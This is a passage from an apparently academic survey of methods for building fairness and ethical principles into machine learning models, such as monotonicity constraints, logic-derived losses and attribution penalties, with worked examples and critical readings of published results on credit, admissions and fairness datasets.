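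The third experiment used 619,327 requests for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose. The label recorded whether a project counted as "exciting", which depended partly on whether it received full funding. Wang and Gupta required that the score never fall as a school's poverty level or the number of students reached rose. In a model with 28 inputs, these constraints did not change AUC. Wang and Gupta also measured a one-sided version of demographic parity, which counts a gap only when a richer group has the higher rate of favourable decisions. The largest such gap between any two of the four poverty levels fell from 0.751 to 0.261 percentage points. The corresponding gap in true positive rates fell only from 0.397 to 0.331 percentage points. Both gaps were already small, so the experiment does not show how the constraints would affect a large inequality.

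### What the constraint implies for groups

Wang and Gupta's first lemma explains why a monotone model limits the gap between groups. Let j stand for richer schools and k for poorer ones, and suppose the model satisfies f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k) and never gives a negative score. Let p_j(x) and p_k(x) be the shares of each group whose other inputs are x, and let C be the largest value of the ratio p_j(x)/p_k(x). The lemma states that the richer group's average score is at most C times the poorer group's average. The proof takes four steps:

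1. The richer group's average score is Σ p_j(x) f(x, j).
2. Replacing f(x, j) with f(x, k) cannot lower this sum, because of the constraint. The average is therefore at most Σ p_j(x) f(x, k).
3. Since p_j(x) is never more than C p_k(x), this new sum is at most C Σ p_k(x) f(x, k).
4. The sum Σ p_k(x) f(x, k) is the poorer group's average score.

Suppose a college scores applicants by the type of school they attended and whether they took part in few or many extracurricular activities:

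| Activities | Share of richer-school applicants | Share of poorer-school applicants | Score, richer school | Score, poorer school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 40% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Many | 60% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The density ratios are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3, so C = 3. The richer group's average is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46, and the poorer group's is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The bound holds, since 0.46 is less than 3 × 0.32 = 0.96.

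In the same example, monotonicity does not give demographic parity. An applicant from a poorer school always scores higher than one from a richer school with the same activities, yet the richer group has the higher average because more of its members have many activities. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The gap would reach the lemma's limit if the college gave everyone with few activities a score of zero and everyone with many activities the same positive score. The richer group's average would then be exactly three times the poorer group's.

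In a second lemma, Wang and Gupta prove that replacing a finished model with the nearest monotone one cannot increase the average gap between neighbouring poverty levels. The gaps add up to the difference in score between the richest level and the poorest, because the middle levels cancel out. The replacement can only lower scores at the richest level and raise them at the poorest, so that difference cannot grow. The gap between two middle levels can grow, however, and in one of their counterexamples the largest gap rises from 0.85 to 1.2.

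Their last two lemmas bound the ratios between groups' approval rates and true positive rates, but are less useful than they look. The bound on approval rates contains the distribution of other inputs among approved people, which depends on the model itself. If P_j and P_k are the approval rates and f is the probability of approval, Bayes' rule turns the bound into

P_j/P_k ≤ (P_j/P_k) × f(x, k)/f(x, j) for every x

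The constraint makes the last fraction at least 1, so the inequality is true however large the gap is. The bound on true positive rates reduces to the same form. Only the first lemma lets a designer bound the gap before training, using just the make-up of the groups.

### Parity without the right direction

Demographic parity does not imply monotonicity either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts all men above a certain height and all women below it. If men and women had the same distribution of heights, and the cut-off were the median, the team would accept half of each group but reject all tall women and short men.

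*Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) shows that trained models can behave similarly. In its simulated example, a higher test score always means better expected performance, but the majority group's scores are more spread out and so include most of the very high ones. An ordinary classifier gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty on the gap in average predictions reduced this ratio to 1.13, but everyone who scored between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance of acceptance than someone who scored 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint to the penalty removed this reversal and gave a ratio of 1.11. The model did this by making the highest scorers less certain of acceptance and lowering the score needed for any chance of it.

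Cole and Williamson say that applicants have reason to resent a decision when a worse score would have brought a better result. They found this problem in real law school data, where women tended to have higher undergraduate grades and lower LSAT scores than men. With a heavy parity penalty and no monotonicity constraint, applicants with high grades could often improve their chances by getting a lower LSAT score. The network did not receive gender as an input, but high grades combined with a low LSAT score made it more likely that an applicant was a woman. This resembles the group detection that Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues later found in image classifiers. A monotonicity constraint prevents this use of the LSAT score, although a network could still infer gender from unconstrained inputs.

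In experiments on the law school data, the COMPAS criminal records and the German credit data, monotone networks had similar or slightly lower accuracy than unconstrained networks with the same parity gap. A designer can therefore combine a parity penalty with a direction constraint, which rules out one objectionable way of lowering the penalty.

### Whether the guarantee generalises

Wang and Gupta claim that "there are no questions of generalization to test data" because the effect of monotonicity constraints does not depend on the data distribution. This is correct for the constraint itself, since the 19 inequalities hold for every applicant, whereas a parity gap that is small on the training data can be larger on new applicants.

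The claim depends on building the constraint into the model. A designer could instead penalise negative slopes at the training examples, but Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such penalties enforce monotonicity only on inputs like those in the data. This is a serious weakness because Wang and Gupta were worried about regions with few training examples, where the penalty would rarely apply.

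Even with a built-in constraint, other properties that the designer cares about may not carry over to new data. In the credit experiment, the constrained model lost far more accuracy on the test data than on the training data. The effect on groups may also change, because C depends on who applies. In the college example, suppose that only 5% of next year's applicants from poorer schools have many activities, instead of 20%. The same model still satisfies the constraint, but the poorer group's average falls from 0.32 to 0.23, and C rises from 3 to 12.

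### When all else is not equal

The constraint compares two people who differ in one input and match in all others. Such pairs may be rare or even impossible. Suppose a hiring model adds 2 points for each year of experience and subtracts 3 for each year of age. It satisfies a constraint that experience must never count against anyone, yet an applicant who works for another year also ages a year and so loses a point overall. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that the method is completely effective only if the designer identifies and constrains all relevant inputs. Here, the designer would have to constrain age as well, and then any input that reveals it, such as the year an applicant left school.

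Some inputs cannot change separately. If a bank's model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, raising income with the ratio fixed means raising debt by the same proportion. A constraint on income then requires that an applicant who earns more and owes proportionally more never score lower, which is probably not what the bank intended.

Wang and Gupta point out that violations can also arise from clean data when an input is missing. They imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. Some of these students are excellent, so a model that uses only grades may correctly learn that people with 2.7 do better than people with 2.9. The constraint forbids this pattern, which protects students with 2.9 from an apparently absurd penalty but underrates those with 2.7. Adding the university as an input would let the model treat both groups better.

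Constraining each input separately also does not limit how inputs compare with one another. A model could penalise a payment 30 days late more than one 90 days late, even though it correctly counts both against the applicant. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, add pairwise constraints for such cases because, they argue, a just system should reward and punish people in proportion. Their weak version compares two inputs only when they have the same value, such as one late payment of each kind, and their strong version drops that restriction.

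Finally, the method needs inputs that can be ordered. Wang and Gupta note that it does not apply directly to addresses, photographs or voice recordings, because one photograph cannot be "more" than another. To apply it to text, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, first have to create ordered scales, for instance from pairs of prompts in which the second is stronger, such as a statement that a medicine has side effects followed by one that it has severe side effects. Simple classifiers trained on these pairs then assign the network's internal state a position on each scale. The constraint applies only to certain layers, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is monotone, so a more serious warning in a prompt could still lead to a more permissive answer.

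### Monotone networks and their uses

An additive model cannot represent interactions, such as experience mattering more in some jobs than in others, but a deep network can. The simplest way to make a deep network monotone is to allow only non-negative weights and activation functions (the fixed curves applied to each weighted sum) that never decrease. Raising an input then never lowers the output of any layer, so it never lowers the network's output. Cole and Williamson built their networks this way, but left the first-layer weights free for inputs that needed no constraint.

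The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network that combines ReLU with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It could not learn that experience helps a lot in the first few years and less after that. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if successive activation functions level off at opposite ends. They also give a formula that uses the sign of each weight to select the end during training.

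Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, place an adjustable curve on every connection in the network and make projection unnecessary. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers ω, from which the program calculates the coefficients γ that shape each curve:

γ₁ = ω₁, and γ_k = γ_(k−1) + exp(ω_k) for later coefficients

An exponential is always positive, so the coefficients rise whatever values training chooses, and rising coefficients produce a rising curve.

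These designs have improved accuracy only slightly on standard tables of personal records. In Sartor and colleagues' comparison on COMPAS, a basic network with non-negative weights was 69.3% accurate and their own network 69.5%. Krasnov and colleagues report 69.6%. On a loan default dataset, the corresponding figures were 65.2%, 65.4% and 65.5%. On this kind of data, a designer who wants to impose a duty therefore loses little accuracy by using an older method.

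Another option is to train an ordinary network and check afterwards whether it is monotone. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), this check is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on large networks in the worst case. The paper therefore describes building monotonicity into the network, or repairing violations during training, as reasonable.

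Most of the recent work has aims other than ethics. Sartor and colleagues include a short statement about the ethics of using COMPAS but evaluate their networks only on prediction. Krasnov and colleagues cite Wang and Gupta among their motivations and list fairness as a possible application, but they don't measure it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes another monotone architecture, this one for certifying safety.

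The constraints are widely used in lending, mostly for reasons other than Wang and Gupta's. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes monotone gradient-boosted trees as the de facto standard in credit modelling. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* attributes such constraints to regulation, which it says forbids a risk score from falling when a risk factor rises. Koklev describes a weaker pressure. Banks must justify their models to supervisors and customers, and this is easier when the models follow economic intuition. Either way, a bank that constrains its repayment inputs also fulfils the duty not to penalise people for paying on time. The duty to favour the less fortunate has no such commercial support, and Wang and Gupta's school funding experiment remains its main test.

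## Losses derived from written principles

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a single input may affect a classifier's output. Banks and regulators, however, usually write their principles as sentences, which can involve several inputs, exceptions and comparisons between people. To train a neural network on the policy "favour applicants with dependants", a bank must first restate it as a logical formula and then turn the formula into a number that changes smoothly with the network's outputs.

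The first step already involves a choice, because "favour" has no exact counterpart in logic. The simplest formula is an implication:

has dependants → approve

This is much stronger than the sentence, since it requires the bank to approve every applicant with dependants, even one who is almost certain to default. Using the formula as a penalty softens this requirement. The ordinary loss still counts a poor repayment record against the applicant, and the penalty adds some weight towards approval, which is closer to what people mean by favouring someone.

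### One applicant, several translations

Suppose the bank's network reads application letters, which do not always mention family. For one applicant, it gives a probability of d = 0.8 that she has dependants and a = 0.4 that the bank should approve her.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the outputs as independent probabilities and ask how likely the rule is to hold. Of the four combinations of dependants and approval, only one breaks the rule, namely dependants and a refusal, and its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.52. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

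−log(1 − d(1 − a)) = −log 0.52 = 0.65

Xu and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary one as a weighted penalty.

Fuzzy logic treats the outputs as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces each logical word with arithmetic. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a framework that trains networks to make a list of formulas as true as possible. Their preferred operators are

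- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

For the bank's applicant, the last of these gives 1 − 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.52, the same number as before. The loss is one minus this truth value, or 0.48. Other versions of "if … then" give different values. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each loss pushes the network to raise a and to lower d.

| Translation | Truth of the rule | Loss | Push to raise approval | Push to lower "has dependants" |
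|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| Product logic, 1 − d + da | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz, min(1, 1 − d + a) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Kleene–Dienes, max(1 − d, a) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel, a if d > a, otherwise 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matters because an implication is also true when its condition is false. A network can therefore satisfy the bank's rule by approving parents or by learning not to identify them as parents. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) compares the operators on this point. The Kleene–Dienes version changes whichever side is already closer to satisfying the rule, which here is the approval. The Gödel version only ever raises the conclusion. The paper counts this as a fault because, for factual rules, it is often better to lower confidence in the condition. A bank with a moral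 rule would want only the conclusion to change.

The problem disappears if the bank records dependants on a form, since d is then fixed at 1. But the semantic loss becomes −log a, or 0.92, which is the ordinary log loss for an application labelled "approve". Xu and colleagues' definition includes an axiom that a rule about a single output must act like a label. With a form, the bank's principle therefore adds a second label, with weight λ, to every applicant with dependants. If loan officers refused the applicant, the two labels conflict, and the combined loss −log(1 − a) − λ log a is smallest at a = λ/(1 + λ). This approval probability is 0.2 when λ = 0.25, and exceeds one half only when λ exceeds 1.

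When a rule links several outputs, adding the semantic loss makes a network follow the rule more often than training on labels alone. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a network had to mark the connections in the shortest path across a small grid, under the rule that the marked connections must form a path. The semantic loss raised the share of test predictions that obeyed the rule from 7% to 70%. In another experiment, a network had to rank four types of sushi by a person's taste, and the share of valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. The share of individually correct outputs fell by about three percentage points in both cases. Although the penalty captures the rule exactly, 30% of the path predictions and 45% of the rankings still broke it.

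### Equivalent rules with unequal losses

Two formulas that are true in exactly the same circumstances always have the same semantic loss, but their truth values in fuzzy logic can differ. With the product operators, "approve" has a truth of 0.4 for the applicant above, but "approve and approve" has a truth of 0.16. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one category. One had a truth of 1 whatever the network predicted, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could guide training.

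Badreddine and colleagues give an example that fits the bank well. Three applicants have approval scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, only the last two have dependants, and truth is averaged over people. "Everyone, if they have dependants, is approved" has a truth of (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83, because the rule holds trivially for the first applicant. "Everyone who has dependants is approved" is equivalent in classical logic, but it covers only two people and has a truth of 0.75. If those two were the only applicants with dependants in a pool of 100, the first version would have a truth of 0.995, and refusing both outright, with scores of 0, would reduce it only to 0.98.

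The words "for all" also need a formula. If tᵢ is the rule's truth for applicant i, Badreddine and colleagues use

1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − tᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p rises, it moves towards the truth value for the worst-treated applicant. For three applicants with truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it gives 0.70 at p = 1, 0.59 at p = 2 and 0.44 at p = 5. The choice of p therefore determines how much good treatment of most people can make up for bad treatment of one.

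The semantic loss becomes harder to compute as outputs are added, because the number of combinations to consider doubles with each one. For complicated rules, Xu and colleagues first compile the formula into a circuit that computes the probability efficiently, but exact compilation is theoretically hard for some rules.

### Rules about numbers and comparisons

In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) present a system for training networks on rules that compare numbers. They translate "t is at most t′" into max(t − t′, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product, and prove that the resulting loss is zero exactly when the rule holds.

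The bank's rule might become "the applicant has no dependants, or her approval probability is at least 0.5". DL2 multiplies the losses for the two parts, so an applicant with two dependants and an approval probability of 0.4 has a loss of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The loss is zero once her probability reaches 0.5, whereas the semantic loss would keep pushing it towards 1. A second applicant with the same probability and four dependants has a loss of 0.4. The formula therefore gives larger families more weight, although nobody at the bank decided that it should.

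Fischer and colleagues designed the sum for "and" to avoid the zero gradients that some fuzzy operators produce even when a rule is violated. Suppose the rule is to approve two particular applicants, and both have scores of 0.2. The Łukasiewicz version of "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0), which is zero here and stays zero after any small change in the scores, so it provides no gradient for training to follow. The DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and falls when either score rises.

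DL2 can also express the comparison in "favour". Let x be an applicant with dependants and x′ an otherwise identical applicant without any. The rule that f(x′) must not exceed f(x) becomes

max(f(x′) − f(x), 0)

This is Wang and Gupta's monotonicity constraint rewritten as a penalty. Such penalties normally work only near the training data, as Sartor and colleagues objected. But before each training step, DL2 searches for inputs that break the rule, including inputs outside the training set, and trains the network on those it finds. The search can still miss violations.

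### Fairness conditions as axioms

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, used Logic Tensor Networks to reduce differences between groups. They started with simulated credit customers whose true quality did not depend on gender, although the recorded features were biased. They divided the women into five bands by customer quality, did the same with the men, and added one axiom for each band:

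for every woman x and every man y in the band: default(x) ↔ default(y)

The double arrow means that both statements are true or both are false. The researchers first trained a network on the labels alone, measured how unequally it treated the groups, and then continued training with the five axioms added. The disparity fell from 0.64 to under 0.001.

They present the axioms as a version of Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. The translation into fuzzy logic changes that principle. With product operators, and the double arrow written as two implications joined by "and", the axiom's truth for a pair with scores a and b is

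(1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab)

Two people who both score 0.5 are treated the same, yet the rule's truth value is only 0.56. For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.75. The loss is therefore lower for a slightly unequal pair of confident predictions than for an equal pair of uncertain ones. Garg and colleagues' penalty on the difference between two scores does not have this side effect.

The principle changed again when Wagner and d'Avila Garcez moved to real data, where nobody knows each person's true quality. They used the network's own scores instead, dividing women into fifths by rank among women and men into fifths by rank among men. A woman in the top fifth of women then counts as similar to a man in the top fifth of men, however different their records are. If the network satisfied all five axioms exactly, each fifth of the women would get the same decision as the matching fifth of the men, so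 the two groups would have equal approval rates, which is demographic parity.

On the Adult, German and COMPAS datasets, the method met the fairness thresholds proposed in an earlier study, and its accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that study's. The two studies used networks of different sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the axioms. Han and colleagues also found no stable gender bias in the German data, which weakens the evidence from that dataset.

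Wagner and d'Avila Garcez call each axiom a "soft constraint" and describe their approach as a form of regularisation. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites this line of work and claims that the logical constraints hold by design, which would give stronger guarantees than regularisation, but the method does not support that claim.

### Rules that produce ethical targets

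Rossini, Croce and colleagues (2020), in *Actionable Ethics through Neural Learning*, do not convert a rule directly into a loss. Their rules first rate each possible decision, and a network then learns to predict the ratings. They propose the objective

L = L_F + β L_E

where L_F measures fit to past decisions, L_E measures compliance with ethical principles, and β has the role of λ.

They call their rules truth-makers. Each one takes an applicant and a decision and returns two probability distributions, one for ethical benefit and one for ethical risk, over a five-point scale from very low to very high. The distributions are bell-shaped and centred on the value that the rule specifies. The experiment used two truth-makers, which favour parents and foreign workers. The first works as follows, where "low-risk" is the verdict that leads to a loan:

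| Applicant | Benefit and risk if called low-risk | Benefit and risk if called high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, two or more dependants | Very high, very low | Very low, very high |
| Woman, one dependant | High, low | Low, high |
| Man, two or more dependants | High, mild | Low, mild |

If no rule applies, both ratings are mild. A decision counts as compliant when its ratings are closer to the ideal (very high benefit and very low risk) than to the opposite extreme. Rossini and colleagues call this truth-maker "motherhood fostering", but the dataset records how many people an applicant supports, so a woman who supports an elderly parent would also qualify. The rule also treats a woman with one dependant differently from a man with one dependant, which conflicts with the view that group membership should not decide who gets a loan.

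The network has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the application into a list of numbers that the later parts share.
2. A "business expert" learns from this list to reproduce past decisions, under L_F.
3. An "ethics expert" learns from the same list to reproduce the truth-makers' ratings.
4. A final part takes both experts' outputs and assigns a probability to each of the 50 combinations of decision, benefit and risk. This part trains under L_E.

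Rossini and colleagues derive the targets for the final part from the past decision and the rules. They pair compliant decisions with the ideal ratings and the others with the worst ones. They also soften the past decision by leaving some probability for the verdict the bank did not give. With a smoothing factor α of 0.1, the recorded verdict gets 92% and the other 8%.

The program can reach a decision by adding up the probabilities of all 25 combinations for each verdict, or by counting only the permitted combinations, which have high benefit and low risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose the bank called a mother high-risk and the network has learned its targets perfectly. Suppose also that the ideal ratings place 90% of their probability on the permitted combinations and the worst ratings place 1% there. Adding up all combinations gives 0.92 for high-risk and 0.08 for low-risk, so the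 network repeats the bank's refusal. Counting only the permitted ones gives about 0.01 for high-risk and 0.07 for low-risk, so the same trained network approves her. Rossini and colleagues acknowledge that the loss teaches the network to pair ethical decisions with good ratings and does not directly promote those decisions.

### What the German credit results show

The experiments tested the method on the German credit data, which contains 1,000 applicants, 700 of them labelled low-risk. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the number of actual cases plus the number of predicted cases. In the experiments, β changes the targets instead of multiplying the loss. The closer β is to zero, the less the benefit and risk ratings count.

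| Network | α | β | Filter at decision time | Mean F1 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | No | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| Ethical | 0.3 | 0.01 | No | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| Ethical | 0.3 | 0.5 | No | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Ethical | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Ethical | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes | 60.6% | 85.1% |
| Ethical | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 53.8% | 93.0% |
| Ethical | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | 41.2% | 100.0% |

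Without the filter, the ethical networks were at most 1.8 percentage points more compliant than the plain one, a difference of about 18 applicants in 1,000. The large gains all required both the filter and targets that gave the ratings enough weight, so they are poor evidence for what an ethical loss achieves by itself.

Rossini and colleagues say that the strictest setting reached full compliance with less than a 20% loss of F1. But in their table, F1 falls from 66.4% for the plain network to 41.2%, which works out to a loss of 25.2 points, or 38%. The paper does not include this calculation. A loss of less than 20% would fit the next strictest setting, which lost 12.6 points, or 19%, and reached 93.0% compliance.

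A second calculation, also absent from the paper, suggests that the strictest network reached 100% by calling every applicant low-risk. A classifier that did this would have an F1 of 2 × 700/(700 + 1,000) = 82.4% for the low-risk verdict and zero for the high-risk verdict. Its mean would be 41.2%, the same as the strictest network's score. It would also never break either truth-maker, because both favour only the low-risk verdict. The match does not prove that the network approved all 1,000 applicants, since other patterns of errors can produce the same mean, but it is the most natural explanation.

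The bank's past decisions also suggest this. Their compliance was 70%, which is also the share of applicants labelled low-risk. If nearly every applicant triggered one of the rules, compliance would be almost the same as the approval rate. Rossini and colleagues also combine F1 and compliance into a single acceptability score, weighted 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The strictest network has the highest score in their table, 88.2%, but a classifier that approved everyone would get the same score. A bank that chose its model by this score could therefore end up with one that does not assess risk.

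The method also makes it hard to separate a regulariser from a label. L_E is the ordinary log loss between the network's predictions and a set of targets that the program can compute for every application before training starts. These targets are therefore extra labels, as in Ganchev and colleagues' special case, except that rules produced them instead of a panel of people. Using rules removes the need to ask people, but it applies the same few conditions to everyone.

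### A penalty on the morally worst cases

*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) borrows expected shortfall from finance. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and investors use it to limit severe losses that an overall average would hide. If the worst two of ten decisions have moral scores of −0.8 and −0.6, the shortfall for the worst 20% is 0.7, however good the other eight decisions are.

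Aijaz and colleagues calculate the moral score of a case as a weighted sum of six quantities that they construct by hand from the data. These concern the severity, usefulness and duration of consequences, the principles upheld, the principles violated, and the intention. For loan applications, severity is the loan amount divided by income, and usefulness is higher if the loan is for education or medical costs. The researchers accept that other people might construct these quantities differently.

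Their method is meant to act during training. With eᵢ for the moral score of case i, they minimise

log loss + λ · EMS, where EMS = min over τ of [ τ + (1/(1 − θ)) · (1/n) Σ max(τ − eᵢ, 0) ]

Here τ is a threshold for acceptable scores, and θ is supposed to set the share of cases that count as the worst. As printed, the shortfall term cannot influence training, because Aijaz and colleagues compute the scores from the dataset beforehand and the term does not contain the network's prediction. It therefore stays constant when the network's parameters change. The formula also divides by zero at θ = 1, a setting for which they report results.

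Accuracy did change with θ, so their program must have used the moral scores in a way the formula does not describe. On 32,582 loan applications, accuracy fell from 91.9% with no moral term to 91.0% at θ = 0.05, 89.0% at θ = 0.08 and 79.5% at θ = 1. On 770 graduate admissions, it fell from 98.3% to 97.4%, 94.1% and 58.2% at the same settings. For comparison, they also overrode a trained network's decisions with a hard moral rule, which gave an accuracy of 69.5% on the loans and 57.9% on the admissions.

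Aijaz and colleagues expect overriding to give the highest ethical competence, and they treat the similar accuracy at θ = 1 on the admissions data as support. But they report only measures of predictive performance, such as accuracy and F1, and never measure whether the worst decisions improved.

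## Penalties on the evidence a model relies on

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant because of her postcode, and she would in fact have defaulted. The decision was accurate, but anyone who thinks a postcode should never decide a loan will still object. To train a model not to rely on the postcode, a designer needs an attribution, which is a measure of how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. The designer can then penalise attributions to parts of the input that the model shouldn't rely on.

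*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model meant to prioritise care for patients with pneumonia. The model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, a pattern that appeared in the records only because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. A hospital that relied on the model would have given low priority to people in greater danger.

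### Penalising the slope

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as their attribution. This is the slope of the model's output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The designer sets A_nd = 1 if feature d should not matter in case n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log f_k(xₙ) )²

together with a small ordinary penalty on squared parameters. Here f_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. The penalty shrinks slopes on irrelevant features and leaves the relevant ones alone, because nobody knows in advance how steep the relevant slopes should be.

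An invented model with two features shows the effect. Let x₁ be an applicant's repayment record and x₂ her postcode, each +1 if good and −1 if bad, and let the probability of repayment be

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

In the training data, the two features always agree. 80% of applicants with two good features repaid, compared with 20% of those with two bad ones. The fit is best when w₁ + w₂ = ln 4, or about 1.39, and any split of that total fits the labels equally well. The ordinary penalty on squared parameters divides it evenly, at about 0.69 each. A new applicant with a good record and a bad postcode then gets a 50% predicted probability of repayment.

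Now the bank marks the postcode as off limits. The slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − p) − w₂p, so each applicant adds

λ w₂²(1 − 2p)²

With p at 0.8 or 0.2, the penalty is 0.36λw₂². Moving all the weight onto the repayment record reduces the penalty to zero without changing the fit, so for a large λ, training ends with w₁ near 1.39 and w₂ near zero. The applicant with the good record and bad postcode now gets about 80%.

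With two classes, the factor (1 − 2p)² is zero at p = 0.5, so a borderline applicant adds nothing to the penalty, even though a change of postcode would move her probability more than anyone else's. This hardly matters in the logistic model, because all applicants share the same w₂. But a flexible network can have different slopes for different applicants, so it could still use the postcode in borderline cases. Penalising the slope of the logit, which is w₂ in the logistic model, would avoid the problem.

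### Where the gradient penalty works and what it misses

A bank that never wants to use postcodes can just leave them out of the data, so the penalty is more useful when the irrelevant part differs from case to case. Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each. Each digit had its own shade of square in the training images, but the shades were random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% in testing. Penalising the slopes on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on unaltered digits.

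In another test, they added four flower measurements to records of breast tumours so that the measurements helped predict the label. Removing them from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. The penalised network was about equally accurate with and without them.

Both tests favour the method because Ross and colleagues planted the misleading feature and then broke its link with the label. That link would usually still hold in a bank's own test data, so the bank could not use test accuracy to confirm that the penalty had worked.

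They also tried a version that needs no human marks. It trains a network, penalises the features with the steepest slopes, trains another network, and repeats. On the altered digits, one round was enough to recover the normal accuracy. The gain that human marks produced was therefore possible without them, although a person would still have to look at the resulting networks and choose one.

A slope only measures the effect of small changes in an input. Suppose the bank codes postcodes as 0 or 1. A network's output could be flat around both values but jump in between. The penalty would then be zero for every applicant, even though changing the postcode would change the decision. Comparing Garg and colleagues' swapped pairs would detect the jump, because each swap changes the feature outright. Neither method stops a network from inferring the postcode from other inputs, just as networks can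 infer a group that they are not given.

### Rewarding attention to moral words

A designer can also reward a model for using the right evidence. *Morality in The Mundane* (2022) does this for a classifier trained on comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The classifier reads a comment and predicts whether the commenter judges the poster's behaviour inappropriate. Words such as "wife" and "boyfriend" are frequent and informative in these comments, but they may not determine the verdict.

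The added loss draws on a list of 2,041 words connected with moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It acts on the network's attention weights, which set how much each word feeds into the network's summary of the comment. Let aᵢ be the weight on word i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if not. Training minimises

log loss − λ Σᵢ |aᵢ| zᵢ

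with λ = 0.1. If the weights add up to one and the listed words receive 0.3 of the total, the reward is 0.03. Raising their share to 0.9 increases the reward to 0.09. This difference of 0.06 is worth about as much to the objective as raising the probability of the correct verdict from 80% to 85%. The loss rewards attention to a listed word wherever it occurs, even if the word describes somebody other than the person being judged.

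The lexicon barely changed predictive performance. The study tested four network designs on 9,101 comments, with and without the added lexicon-based loss. F1 fell from 83.1% to 82.6% for BERT, a widely used language model, and rose from 86.2% to 86.4% for the best design. The best design's lead of about three points over BERT therefore came from its architecture.

The effect was larger on the words that the method selected as the basis for each prediction. The researchers deleted the selected words and measured how well the network still reproduced its original prediction. A lower score means that the words mattered more. In the best design, the score fell from 63.6% to 52.5% when the researchers selected words by attention, and from 41.3% to 38.9% when they used their preferred selection method.

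These scores measure how much the predictions depended on the selected words, which are not always related to morality. The words selected with the lexicon loss include "cruelty", "bullying" and "punishment", but also "curly", "headband" and "earrings".

### The irrelevant-cue control

A penalty based on human knowledge can improve accuracy even when the knowledge is not the reason for the improvement. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found such a case in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about pictures. Many models make little use of the picture and give whichever answer was most common for that type of question in training. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem because its common answers differ between the training and test sets.

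Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved test accuracy by eight to ten percentage points. Both train the model so that its answers are most sensitive to the regions of an image that people consider relevant. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

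Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the wrong regions marked as relevant. In one version they inverted the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In others they assigned scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
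| Marked by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
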